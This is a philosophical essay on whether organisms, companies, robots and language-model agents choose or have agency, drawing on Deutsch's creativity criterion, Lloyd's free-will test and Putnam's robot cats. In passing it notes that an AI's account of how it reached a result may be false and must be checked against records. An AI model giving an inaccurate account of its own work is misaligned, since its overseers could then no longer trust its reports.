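In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude that ChatGPT fails the conditions of individuality and normativity and only partly meets the condition of asymmetry. It is unclear whether the individual would be the text, the network that transforms it or the hardware, and none of these produces or maintains itself. ChatGPT's developers set the standards by which it does well or badly, and nothing in it deteriorates when it gives a bad answer. They add that it often recognises a mistake only when someone asks about it.

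A language model needs a prompt to start. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that memory, planning and tools can make it less passive, because its own output then shapes what it does next. But they argue that these additions do not give it an identity or standards of its own. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". Its training text is full of human purposes, so its writing has the structure of purposeful speech even though, in their view, it has no purposes.

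The point about mistakes is weaker for agents than for chatbots. Voyager uses GPT-4 to check every attempt, so no person has to point out a failure. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that people still decided to include this check. Their case would then depend on where the standards come from rather than on whether the system detects its failures to meet them.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also contrast AI with a bacterium. They argue that the bacterium continually adapts to its surroundings, whereas AI systems stay within objectives that people have programmed and so lack genuine agency. This is unconvincing as a description of behaviour, because *E. coli* responds to a rise in food in much the same way every time, while Voyager writes a new program when the old one fails.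 If the bacterium is the better example of an agent, it must be because its goals are its own, not because it is more flexible.

Formosa and colleagues distinguish such basic agency from autonomous agency, which requires a choice between worthwhile options. They use the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit who can only decide whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but it doesn't let him direct his own life. By this standard, a bacterium that can only run or tumble also lacks autonomous agency. Formosa and colleagues do not rule out that future artificial systems could have agency, even without consciousness.

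### What is up to a cat

The philosopher Maud van Lier takes a different approach, which does not count the bacterium as an agent. In van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, agents are systems that things can be "up to". In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) give the example of a cat. It can be up to the cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. In their view, whether and how the Mars rover explores is not up to the rover.

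A harder case is the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and has a robot carry them out. The system works independently, but its training and equipment limit how it can do so. Van Lier leaves open whether this is real autonomy or only automation at a higher level.

Because "up to" is hardly clearer than "choose", van Lier and Muñoz-Gil explain what they think "up to" involves. What an agent does depends on what it has learned and achieved, the ways in which it can act, and its surroundings, and its actions change all three. An agent can also form new goals while pursuing those it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may then try cracking other things. Single-celled organisms regulate themselves, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that these organisms are agents in this sense, because their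 reactions seem to depend on what kind of organism they are and not on what the individual has learned.

This account does not require life or consciousness, so a machine could meet it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's best candidates are the characters of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues populated with language-model agents in 2023. Each character starts with a short description of its personality and then keeps a record of what it does. When one of them, Isabella Rodriguez, invited others to a Valentine's party, some changed their plans for the day and passed the invitation on. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think such characters may count as genuine agents within the simulation, although Park and colleagues did not claim this.

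They contrast Smallville with Coscientist, a system that runs real chemical experiments but retains nothing between them. They argue that combining Coscientist's tools with the memory of the Smallville characters could produce an artificial agent, if the combined system could also learn or write new tools. Voyager already does some of this, since it keeps a library of programs and sets its own tasks.

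However, a very simple machine might also pass, such as a thermostat that records when people are at home and sets itself new target temperatures to save energy. It has a history, it affects its surroundings, and it forms new targets to pursue the goal it was given. To exclude it, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would have to say what distinguishes the monkey's new goal from a number that a program has calculated.

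### Having something at stake

Two hypothetical cleaning robots with the same program show what self-maintenance contributes. One stores its program in permanent memory, while the other has its only copy in memory that is erased when the power fails. The second robot's program can run only while the robot has power, and the robot has power only as long as the program takes it to its charger. This comes close to Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, because the running program and the power supply would each eventually stop without the other, and the robot's driving sustains both.

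The second robot has something to lose in a way the first does not, yet both programs measure the same battery, weigh the same options (if they weigh any) and make the same turns. If the first robot does not choose between cleaning and recharging, it is hard to believe a different kind of memory would make the second one choose.

Farnsworth could answer that neither robot builds its own body. He would require a machine that constructs itself from simple components, which no current robot does. Barandiaran and colleagues cannot use this answer as easily, because they explicitly allow for agents that are not alive and have no metabolism.

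Barandiaran and colleagues could, however, appeal to a further requirement they mention in a footnote. The adjustments must come from the system as a whole and not from a part that enforces a fixed standard whatever state the rest is in. The robot's 20% threshold is such a standard. But *E. coli* may have the same problem. Microbiologists have known since the 1960s that it swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, because they fit its receptors. The example they list is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, which is only partly true of the familiar mechanism of runs and tumbles.

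Self-maintenance therefore bears on one part of choice, whether the agent's aims are its own. It does not settle whether the agent has several courses of action open to it or whether it compares them. A defender of the self-maintenance requirement can still insist that an agent chooses only if its aims are its own.

Even as a test of whether an aim is someone's own, survival is too narrow for people. Maria's wish to please her friend does nothing for her metabolism, and a hunger striker's aim endangers his. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that a person is also a network of habits that sustain one another by being exercised. On their view, when they struggle to write a sentence correctly, they are maintaining their identity as philosophers. Perhaps the hunger striker is similarly maintaining his convictions at the expense of his body.

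This answer also makes it easier for a machine to qualify. A Smallville character that has often done something musical may add "I like music" to its memory, which makes it more likely to do so again. This small loop sustains itself, much like a habit. The note does not fade if the character stops making music, whereas a habit weakens when someone gives it up. But engineers could easily make the note fade, and it would be strange if that change decided whether the character's goals were its own.

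### Whose goals are they?

Farnsworth concedes that an organism does not choose its highest goal, which he calls its "master function". Natural selection produced it and the organism inherited it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil similarly treat goals from a programmer and goals from "mother nature" as both given in advance. If choice requires a goal that originates with the agent, neither the bacterium nor the model qualifies.

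One difference is that natural selection has no purposes, whereas developers train a model to serve theirs. To test whether this matters, suppose engineers alter the receptors of *E. coli* so that it swims towards a pollutant they want to find. The cell still maintains itself, but swimming towards the pollutant serves only the engineers. Now suppose the cell can also feed on the pollutant. Swimming towards it then helps keep the cell alive, which on the account of Barandiaran and colleagues would make the goal the cell's own, even though engineers put it there. On this account, whether a goal is a system's own depends on what the goal does for the system now, regardless of its origin.

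A language model's trained goals may also help keep it in existence, since a company is more likely to keep running a model that its customers like. But the company supplies the servers and the electricity, so the model resembles the kitten that its mother keeps warm. A language-model agent that earned money and used it to rent its own servers would more plausibly count as maintaining itself.

Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because others have imposed the systems' "values" on them through training and feedback. This comparison suggests at most that AI systems are less autonomous, not that they do not choose. A woman brought up to obey her husband may have values that are not fully her own, and we may think her less autonomous as a result, but she still chooses what to say to her sister. Formosa and colleagues add that, unlike people,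 current AI systems cannot critically revise the values they were given. If so, the important difference between people and these systems is the ability to revise goals, which a bacterium also lacks.

### Companies

List counts companies among the agents that can choose, and they are a useful test because they are neither organisms nor machines. In a bakery, for example, sales pay the wages, the wages keep the bakers coming to work, and the bakers make the bread to sell. If any of these stops for long, the others stop too. The bakery also replaces its staff and ovens over the years, and it can raise its prices to avoid bankruptcy.

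The bakery therefore plausibly meets Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, which allows for networks of social processes as well as chemical ones. It meets Farnsworth's standard less well, because the bakers would exist without the bakery. They also belong to families and clubs, and his formal definition of a closed system allows its parts to belong to something else only if that thing contains the whole system.

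As with the robots, the threat of bankruptcy does not determine whether the bakery chooses. A company with large reserves has less at stake from day to day than one that is nearly bankrupt, but it may compare its options just as carefully. If the bakery counts as self-maintaining because its sales pay for its staff, it is also unclear why it would stop counting if its owners gradually replaced the staff with software and robots, as long as sales paid for the electricity and repairs.

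## Altman's test for a future GPT: whether any test can show choice without an explanation

Barandiaran and Farnsworth look at what keeps a system in existence, whereas David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, looks at what it can create. He thinks that people, unlike ordinary computer programs, create explanations and choose their own aims. He has long doubted that a test could detect this ability in a machine, but in September 2025 he accepted one.

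### A model that solves quantum gravity

In a conversation with Deutsch on 24 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, imagined that a future model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity, the open problem of how gravity fits with quantum theory. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes him as saying that GPT-8 could also "tell you its story of how it did it", including "why it decided to work on that". Its answer would still look like the output of a language model. Altman asked whether GPT-8 would then be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general abilities of a human mind. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes."

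Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. But Deutsch uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to create explanations, not skill in many subjects, and a single great explanation might be enough to show that ability.

It would be hard to tell whether GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a Science 2.0 article by a theoretical physicist, points out that a theory can be mathematically sound and still be wrong about nature. General relativity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, but physicists also wanted a new prediction. The theory implied that the Sun bends starlight by twice the Newtonian amount, and astronomers checked this during an eclipse in 1919. GPT-8's theory might have to wait years for a comparable check.

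The story bears more directly on choice, because GPT-8 would have to explain why it picked this problem. The story would also have to be true, and a fluent one may not be, since people and language models both sometimes give false accounts of what they did. We would have to check it against what happened while the model was working.

### Creating explanations and choosing aims

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch reserves "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge. His example is someone who learns by watching a man cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. To imitate him sensibly, she has to guess what he is trying to achieve and what each step contributes. Most first guesses are wrong, so she also has to criticise and replace them.

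Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating cannot do this, because it only adjusts the observer's confidence in guesses she already has. For instance, an observer who applies the test by Orseau and colleagues can watch the triangle for as long as she likes, but the list of goals it might have will not grow unless somebody thinks of a new one.

Deutsch regards aims as ideas, which people create and revise as they do other ideas. He contrasts this with chess engines, which programmers have improved since 1948 by narrowing the search to moves likely to serve a fixed goal. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, give up a winning position for a more interesting one, or invent another game. He describes human thinking as primarily "choosing motivations" in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

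The idea that people choose their own aims seems to lead to a regress. If someone chooses an aim for a reason, that reason presumably reflects another aim, so she cannot have chosen them all. Deutsch could answer that no aim has to come first. She can guess at a new aim, criticize it in light of her current aims, and, if she finds no fault with it, later use it as a reason to drop one of them. Aims could change this way without a fixed ultimate goal, but this does not show that human aims do change this way.

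None of this requires an undetermined future. Deutsch told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that the multiverse, the collection of parallel universes he believes in, is deterministic, but that people can still create things the laws of physics do not explain, because explaining is different from predicting. List says much the same about intentions and particles. Deutsch also thinks that an AGI with a random number generator would still be an AGI if engineers replaced the generator with a deterministic formula whose output only looks random.

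The ability to create explanations is a very demanding criterion for choice. Great apes and chess computers, on which List and McCarthy disagree, would both fail it, since Deutsch holds that no living ape except humans can imitate complex new behaviour with understanding. It is also unclear what this ability contributes to an ordinary choice. Maria compares two restaurants without explaining anything new, and she does not reconsider her wish to please her friend. Deutsch could say that Maria, unlike the booking program, was able to reconsider it. But this describes what kind of being Maria is, and someone could still hold that a simpler being chooses between restaurants in the same way.

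### What the judge has to explain

Whether a machine creates explanations is a separate question from whether its judge needs an explanation of how people choose. A machine might create explanations even if nobody understood how it did so, as people did long before anyone studied the brain. Conversely, an engineer can completely explain a thermostat, even though it creates no explanations itself.

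Deutsch's doubts about testing concern the judge. In 2019 he wrote that an AGI has no "specifiable functionality", meaning that no fixed rule determines what counts as a successful output for a given input. If someone may answer a question, reject it or ask a better one, an examiner cannot write the marking scheme in advance. His essay *Creative Blocks* (2012) similarly argues that what distinguishes human brains cannot be specified as other attributes of programs can. He illustrates the difficulty with a school that teaches disobedience and sets an exam in it, which pupils could presumably pass by staying away.

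His criterion is also hard to apply with a test that looks only at outputs. It concerns who created the knowledge, and a machine can produce the same output whether it or somebody else created that knowledge. A table of chess moves, for example, contains the results of earlier work by a person or another program. To find out how much others contributed, we need to know how the output came about.

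Deutsch may have accepted Altman's test because it included an explanation of where the solution came from. GPT-8 can tell the story of its discovery as well as give the solution, and Deutsch thinks we know that people are general intelligences "by telling their story". He had also written in 2019 that we would probably recognise an AGI when we saw one, even though this would not help anyone build it.

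Deutsch is asking here for a modest kind of explanation. A historian can explain why Einstein worked on gravity, which ideas he tried and why he gave some up, without knowing what his neurons were doing. Deutsch told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, but he added that such questions are a matter for argument, not proof. He can therefore accept a good explanation of one discovery even though nobody has a general theory of creativity.

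### A decider that cannot foresee its decision

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) proposed a test of four questions that a decider can give itself. Does it make decisions? Does it reach them by recursive reasoning, the kind of step-by-step reasoning a computer can carry out? Can it model, at least partly, its own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can it predict its own decisions? A decider passes if it can truthfully answer yes to the first three and no to the last.

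Lloyd bases the last question on Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) sets out his version. A decider is a program, d, that reads the description of a problem, k, and answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, or else runs forever. Suppose there were a perfect predictor, f(d, k), which always finished and correctly gave 1, 0 or "no answer". Since a program is itself a text, a decider can also read a program. We can then build a contrary decider, c, which uses the predictor to find out what a program will answer when it reads its own text, and gives a different answer:

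c(d) = 0 if f(d, d) = 1, otherwise c(d) = 1

Now let c read its own text. If the prediction is that c will answer 1, c answers 0. If the prediction is 0 or "no answer", c answers 1. The predictor is wrong in every case, so no perfect predictor can exist.

The proof rules out a single method that works for all deciders, but many particular deciders are still easy to predict, such as a program that always answers yes, or List when someone offers him wine. If every decider has to answer within a time limit, a universal predictor is possible, because it can run each decider until the limit. But it can't always be faster than the deciders. If deciders had 1,000 steps and the predictor always needed only 900, the contrary decider could run the predictor and use the remaining steps to do the opposite. Lloyd concludes that nobody, including the decider, can in general learn what the decision will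 be without a process at least as involved as making it.

The argument holds whether or not the world is deterministic. It helps explain why a decision feels open to whoever is making it, and it supports McCarthy's remark that a chess program has to treat every legal move as available until it has finished calculating. But it does not show that anyone chooses, because a program that makes no choices, such as one adding a long column of figures, may also have no quicker way to reach its result.

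Lloyd claims only that a decider that passes his test will tend to believe it has free will, so the test is for a belief, which may be mistaken. A language model might also give the right answers to its four questions because Lloyd's paper was in the model's training text.

### The automaton that drinks tea

A decider may be unable to predict its own choices, and observers may be unable to predict them either. People sometimes take the observers' inability as a sign of freedom. Naval, for instance, suggested to Deutsch that creativity leaves room for free will because we don't know where creativity comes from. But if free will depended on that ignorance, people would lose some of it whenever psychologists learned more about the sources of creativity.

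Hadley's *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon* shows how easily a machine can be unpredictable. He imagines a fairground automaton that pours a cup of tea when someone inserts a coin, then either drinks it or leaves it. Two cogs in a closed box control a lever. The automaton drinks on every second turn and every seventh turn, except when the two coincide, as on turn 14. A spectator would need some time to work out the pattern. With ten cogs and ten gear ratios for each, the box would have ten billion internal states. Another cog might move the lever only once in 999,983 turns, and the change would look spontaneous.

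Hadley then compares this machine with one that depends on a quantum process and is therefore undetermined. Anyone could record the second machine's decisions and cut them into the cogs of the first, which would then produce the same sequence. He concludes that no conceivable test could distinguish an undetermined agent from a complicated automaton by their decisions.

A recording covers only a fixed series of decisions, but an examiner can ask new questions, so the automaton would need a stored answer for every possible conversation. Like a complete table for chess, this would be far too large to build, but it is possible in principle for an exam of limited length, and Hadley's argument requires only that. Hadley also notes that exact replicas of the automaton would decide alike in identical conditions, which we can check with a program but not with a person.

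Hadley's conclusion matters most to people who think free will requires an undetermined future, because they could never tell from someone's decisions whether that person had free will. A compatibilist can accept the conclusion without much trouble. The conclusion also doesn't rule out other kinds of evidence, such as the code that distinguishes McCarthy's two tic-tac-toe programs.

Hadley does propose a test for what people ordinarily call free will, the ability to do otherwise. He imagines an alien in a spacesuit who may be a free agent or a robot. We challenge it to do something rare and pointless, such as going close to a fire, and it passes if challenges change what it does. He thinks a deterministic machine could pass too if it had a goal he calls independence, which it satisfies by responding to challenges. Suppose a robot gives 10 points to signing its name with its right hand and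 2 to using its left, so it always uses the right. If someone asks whether it has to, and independence adds 9 points to the left, the left now scores 11 and the robot signs with that hand.

The test rewards compliance. A robot that does whatever it is told would go to the fire at once and pass. Martin Luther, challenged to recant just to prove that he could, would presumably have refused and failed. Deutsch's test of disobedience has the same flaw, because the examiner cannot tell from the act alone whether the candidate obeyed or decided.

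### Mathematics that nobody wrote

A machine might create explanations before anyone can explain how it does so, which is a difficulty for Deutsch's position that was less visible in 2012. In *Creative Blocks* (also carried by Oxford Martin School, 2012), he wrote that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. Engineers have since found a way to build systems by training networks, without knowing how to program the abilities that result. They can examine a network after training it, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

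Deutsch's own account of human origins makes this easier to imagine. He thinks that evolution, a process without understanding, produced the first thinkers and favoured them because they could preserve their culture by imitating their elders. He also thinks they hardly innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. If selection for good imitation once produced the ability to create explanations, training a model to imitate human writing might do so too. Deutsch would reply that our ancestors had to guess the purpose of what they copied, whereas a model may reproduce only the surface of the text. That may be true, but his general argument cannot establish what happens inside the model.

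Mathematics now provides some evidence. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers covering 372 groups of results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers for years?* An unreleased model had produced them while working on thousands of questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

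A Lean check has limits. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, which took the model about 88 hours. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the published paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. On 26 October, the company claimed three more results. It released the model's output for two but withheld the 1,147-page proof of the third, which concerns the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, so mathematicians at large could not check it.

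Even with these reservations, the model has probably found many correct proofs that nobody had published. Deutsch cannot consistently dismiss them as recombinations of known ideas, because he told Naval that a skyscraper is more than a recombination of what people knew when they banged rocks together, and that the pterodactyl's ability to fly existed nowhere before it evolved. But that ability arose without anyone thinking, so a proof's novelty alone does not establish that the model created an explanation.

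Deutsch distinguishes evolution from design guided by explanation by how they search. Evolution changes an organism in small steps, each of which has to survive, while an explanation lets an engineer jump to a new design and reject a bad one without building it. Blind trial and error would not get far in mathematics. If a proof had 100 steps and there were ten plausible moves at each, there would be 10^100 sequences to try, and a checker can confirm that a step is valid without showing that it brings the proof any closer. Something must therefore be guiding the model. It could be an understanding of the problem or a trained sense of which steps usually work, and we can't determine which from a list of finished proofs.

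### Who supplied the ideas and the questions

The Navier–Stokes proof shows how hard it can be to find out who contributed what. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied the allegations, Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that mathematicians working on closely related results had used OpenAI's products with unpublished drafts. OpenAI initially said it could not rule out that anonymised data from such use had helped to improve its models. No evidence shows that the model behind the proof was trained on private work, but reading the proof alone could not settle the matter.

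Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using questions whose answers nobody has published. The physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected such questions from other physicists. Each takes a leading expert about a day to solve. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, solved nearly 90% of them. The model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, though like any physicist it relied on physics that other people had discovered.

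Deutsch could accept all this and reply that people set the problems. Raju's contributors chose theirs, and OpenAI decided that its model would do mathematics. The model could not switch to a subject it found more interesting. According to a summary of an earlier talk (Deutsch and Siskin, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*), he argued that progress in AI is not progress towards AGI, and he could regard better proofs as progress only in AI. This reply is fair about choosing aims but not about creating explanations, because a doctoral student can explain something new even if her supervisor chose the problem.

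He could also say that a proof is not always an explanation. A computer that checks thousands of separate cases may establish that a theorem is true without showing anyone why. Hindustan Times describes many of the papers from AI companies as "almost impenetrable to human minds". But the model may understand a proof and explain it badly, as some mathematicians do. The model would give better evidence of understanding if it could use the idea behind one proof to solve a quite different problem, or identify which assumption the result depends on.

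However, people may not have chosen all the questions. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed these questions itself. *Scientific American* asked OpenAI about this and received no answer.

If they are right, the model did part of what Altman required of GPT-8. How much this means depends on how the model came to pose the question. An engineer may have told it to generate thousands of open questions and try them all, in which case it resembles Voyager, which sets its own tasks but cannot change the goal they serve. Or it may have noticed a gap while working on something else, put aside an easier problem and pursued the new one because it expected to learn more. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems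 its model failed to solve, for the sake of open science. If the company also published who or what had posed each problem, and when the model gave one up for another, people could begin to check which of these happened instead of relying on the model's own account.

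## Robot cats: whether the verdict must wait for a full account of human choice

Deutsch accepted Altman's test although nobody has a general theory of how people create explanations. Someone stricter might say that we can't tell whether a machine chooses until scientists find out what choosing is in people. Whether that is right depends partly on how the word "choice" gets its meaning. Philosophers have used an example about cats to study how words get their meaning.

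### Cats controlled from Mars

In 1962, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined that all the things we call cats turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. Putnam thought this would mean that cats are robots, while Jerrold Katz thought we should say that there are no cats. If someone said "Cats have turned out to be robots", Katz would take her to mean only that the things she had been calling cats were robots.

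In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam replied that we could explain away any sentence in this way. He added that it would be natural to say "There are no cats" if everyone had been hallucinating and cats were like pink elephants. But if the thing asleep on the sofa is a robot, it still exists, and people will go on calling it the cat.

Putnam explains that we use "cat" for whatever has the same nature as the usual examples, even if we don't know what that nature is. People used "water" this way before anyone knew that water is H₂O. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but consists of something else. He held that this liquid is not water, because it doesn't share the nature of ours. Speakers can also rely on experts. The New Statesman (2025) gives the example of someone who can't tell one mushroom from another but still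 refers to chanterelles when she says "chanterelle", because other people can tell them apart. It also quotes a philosopher who says, "We're all externalists now", meaning that philosophers widely accept that things outside a speaker's head help determine what her words mean.

The claim that cats could turn out to be robots is compatible with the claim that cats could not have been anything but animals. *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* (1990), a doctoral dissertation, examines how both can be true when we already know that cats are animals. Putnam distinguishes what someone might discover from what could have been the case. If cats are animals, a robot on Twin Earth that looks like a cat is not a cat, but someone who had never looked inside a cat could not rule out finding wires. Everyone is still in roughly that person's position with regard to choice.

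Putnam extended his account from nouns to verbs such as "grow". A machine shaped like a lemon might get bigger on a machine shaped like a tree, but he denied that it would really be growing. If "choose" works like "grow", a program that compares options and picks one might not be choosing, even if it looked from outside as though it were.

### Choice as a natural kind

A natural kind is a class of things that belong together because of what they are like, not because people have decided to group them. Suppose choices are a natural kind, and that whenever people choose in the ordinary way, their brains go through some process P. "Choice" would then be a name for P. Maria chose the Italian restaurant, since her booking is an ordinary case of choosing. Whether the booking program chose would depend on whether it also went through P, which we couldn't know until someone found out what P is.

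Heller (1996), in *The mad scientist meets the robot cats*, applied Putnam's idea to free action. Compatibilists had proposed definitions of acting freely, such as acting on desires that one endorses. Their critics imagined a mad scientist who secretly gives someone the desires and endorsements that the definition requires. If we feel that the victim is not free, the definition does not capture our concept of freedom. Heller pointed out that compatibilism might survive this objection, because our concept of a thing can differ from the thing's nature. A child's concept of water includes nothing about hydrogen, yet water is H₂O. Similarly, compatibilists may have described what free action is, even if they have not described what people have in mind when they talk about it.

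In *Free Choices Are a Natural Kind*, Deery argues that free choices involve a cluster of capacities suitably related to each other and to the world. On this view, people choose freely most of the time as long as they exercise these capacities, and their beliefs about free choice don't affect what the term refers to. In *Naturally Free Action* (2021), Deery also considers whether artificially intelligent agents might ever act freely. A cluster leaves more room for them than a single process such as P would, since a machine could have some of the capacities and lack others. It would then be a borderline case, and further research on people might not change that.

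An obvious objection is to imagine discovering that Martians had always controlled everything people do, rather than everything cats do. On the simplest natural-kind view, we ought to conclude that free choice is a form of control from Mars, just as cats would be robots. Most of us would conclude that nobody had ever chosen freely. If so, we do not use "free choice" as Putnam thinks we use "cat". Deery calls this the central obstacle to such a view and maintains that his version overcomes it. Using his definition, he could reply that the capacities of a person controlled from Mars are not related to the world in the right way. But the usual examples were supposed to settle what free choice is, and this reply would use the definition to reject all of them at once.

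Human choice may also have no single underlying process to discover. Putnam discusses jade, a name for two minerals that look and feel the same but have quite different compositions. He adds that some diseases, such as tuberculosis, turned out to have a common cause, while others share only their symptoms. The laboratory experiments suggest that human choice could be like jade. Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before arbitrary choices but not before deliberate ones, and the models that fit a one-second judgement of brightness do not explain how someone decides whether to take a job abroad. In Putnam's view, when a term covers enough different hidden structures, those structures become irrelevant and whether something falls under the term depends on its observable characteristics. If this were true of choice, a machine could qualify as choosing by what it does.

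Even a single process would leave a question open, because we can describe it in more than one way. Suppose P consists of groups of neurons that compete until one suppresses the rest. A biologist may say that this requires neurons, while an engineer may say that it requires only competing signals, which a chip can provide. Putnam acknowledges the difficulty in general terms. He says that two samples count as the same liquid if they agree in their important properties, and that which properties are important depends on our interests. He also imagines Martian animals that look just like tigers but have a silicon-based chemistry, and says that whether they are tigers depends on the context. So a finished science of human choice would show what machines and people have in common, but we would still have to decide whether that was enough to say that machines choose.

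### Choice as a role

Some words refer to anything that does a certain job. Putnam's example is "hunter", which means one who hunts. We can tell that someone is a hunter without knowing anything about her muscles. On a functional view, a chooser is likewise anything with states that represent several options, rank them by its aims, and thereby determine what it does. McCarthy's theory and List's three conditions are functional accounts in this sense.

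We then need to know what role choosing plays, but not how brains carry it out. An engineer can investigate whether the booking program chooses by looking for states that play this role, without waiting for a full account of human choice.

This view would have a surprising consequence if psychologists found that people never compare options. Suppose people always act on their first impulse and make up their reasons afterwards, as some participants in the choice-blindness experiments seem to have done. McCarthy's chess program would still meet his criterion, since the finding wouldn't change how the program works, but Maria would not. Many people would refuse to accept that the program chooses and Maria doesn't, and would say that we must have described the role wrongly. They would then be treating people as the standard, as the natural-kind view does.

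A functionalist can accept the correction. The description of the role came from watching people, and better observations can improve it. If it turned out, for instance, that people with severely blunted feelings can list options well but never settle on one, we might add to the role whatever feelings contribute to that step. The verdict on a machine could then change, depending on whether anything in the machine made the same contribution. A functionalist therefore needs the study of people to provide an accurate description of the role in terms of options and reasons, which is much less than a full account of how brains fill it.

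Another worry is how much detail the role should include. A thermostat fits a role defined only as "adjust behaviour to reach a target", but only people will fit one that includes every quirk of human decision-making, such as the tendency to like an option more after choosing it. Putnam thought that a word such as "pencil" can be used both for things with the nature of ordinary pencils and for anything that meets a loose description. People may well use "choice" in both ways too, in which case two people could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether the booking program chooses.

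### The willing bridegroom

In the 1950s, the philosopher Antony Flew argued that we need no theory to know that people sometimes act freely. We teach the expression "of his own free will" through cases like that of a man who marries the woman he wants, under no pressure from anyone. If that is what the expression means, Flew thought, no discovery could show that nobody ever acts of his own free will.

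Critics replied that people can learn a word from examples to which it does not apply. Villagers once taught their children the word "witch" by pointing at particular women, none of whom had magical powers. Similarly, if we learned that a hypnotist had made the bridegroom fall in love that morning, we would withdraw the claim that he married freely, though he looked exactly as willing as before. So saying that he "married freely" seems to involve some assumption about what lies behind his apparent willingness, and that assumption could be false.

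Latham (2019), in *The Conceptual Impossibility of Free Will Error Theory*, defends a conclusion close to Flew's. He argues that, given the concept of free will people use, their judgements about which actions are free cannot be systematically false. On his view, people could be wrong about whether a particular bridegroom marries freely, but not about nearly all bridegrooms.

Even if Flew and Latham are right about people, their arguments do not settle whether machines choose, because nobody teaches a child the word "choose" by pointing to a language-model agent. People say that their navigation app chose the motorway, but they also say that the car refuses to start, so such remarks may not be meant literally. If ordinary use settles the matter, we have to find out how people would describe a machine once they understood it, and several researchers have asked them.

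### What people say about robots

In 2015, Shepherd asked participants to imagine robots that live among people and behave just like them. One robot, Sal, finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. Participants tended to judge Sal free and responsible if they had read that the robots were conscious, but not if they had read the opposite. However, the conscious robots also deliberated consciously about what to do, and the others did not. The answers about the nonconscious Sal may therefore reflect a belief that it had not thought about the wallet.

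Nahmias and colleagues removed this difference in two experiments with students at Georgia State University. In the first, 324 participants read about robots that differed from people only on the inside, or about people who did the same things. One character, Ryan, stands in a shop with two boxes of cereal, hesitates for a minute and puts one back. Participants then rated statements about free will, emotion, reasoning and other capacities on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the robots lower than the people on both free will and reasoning. Ratings did not detectably differ between robots that had learned from experience and robots that engineers had fully programmed in advance.

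In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the robots really felt pain and emotions, and others that the robots only appeared to. The analysis covered 278 students. Those who read about conscious robots attributed somewhat more free will to them, but the difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. They did not hold the conscious robots more responsible or think them better at reasoning.

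Describing the robots as conscious no longer predicted participants' free-will ratings once the researchers accounted for how far each participant thought the robots could feel emotions such as fear, pride or guilt. Ratings of the robots' ability to experience sounds or smells did not help explain the free-will ratings. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people see an agent as free only if things can matter to it. This is reasonable, but the researchers varied consciousness, not emotion, so perhaps participants inclined to think of the robots as human gave them both emotions and free will.

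Another limitation of these experiments is that their free-will scale combined eight statements, including that the robots can make choices, that they can do otherwise and that what they do is up to them. We can't tell from the total whether participants would have agreed that Ryan the robot chose the cereal and disagreed only with the rest.

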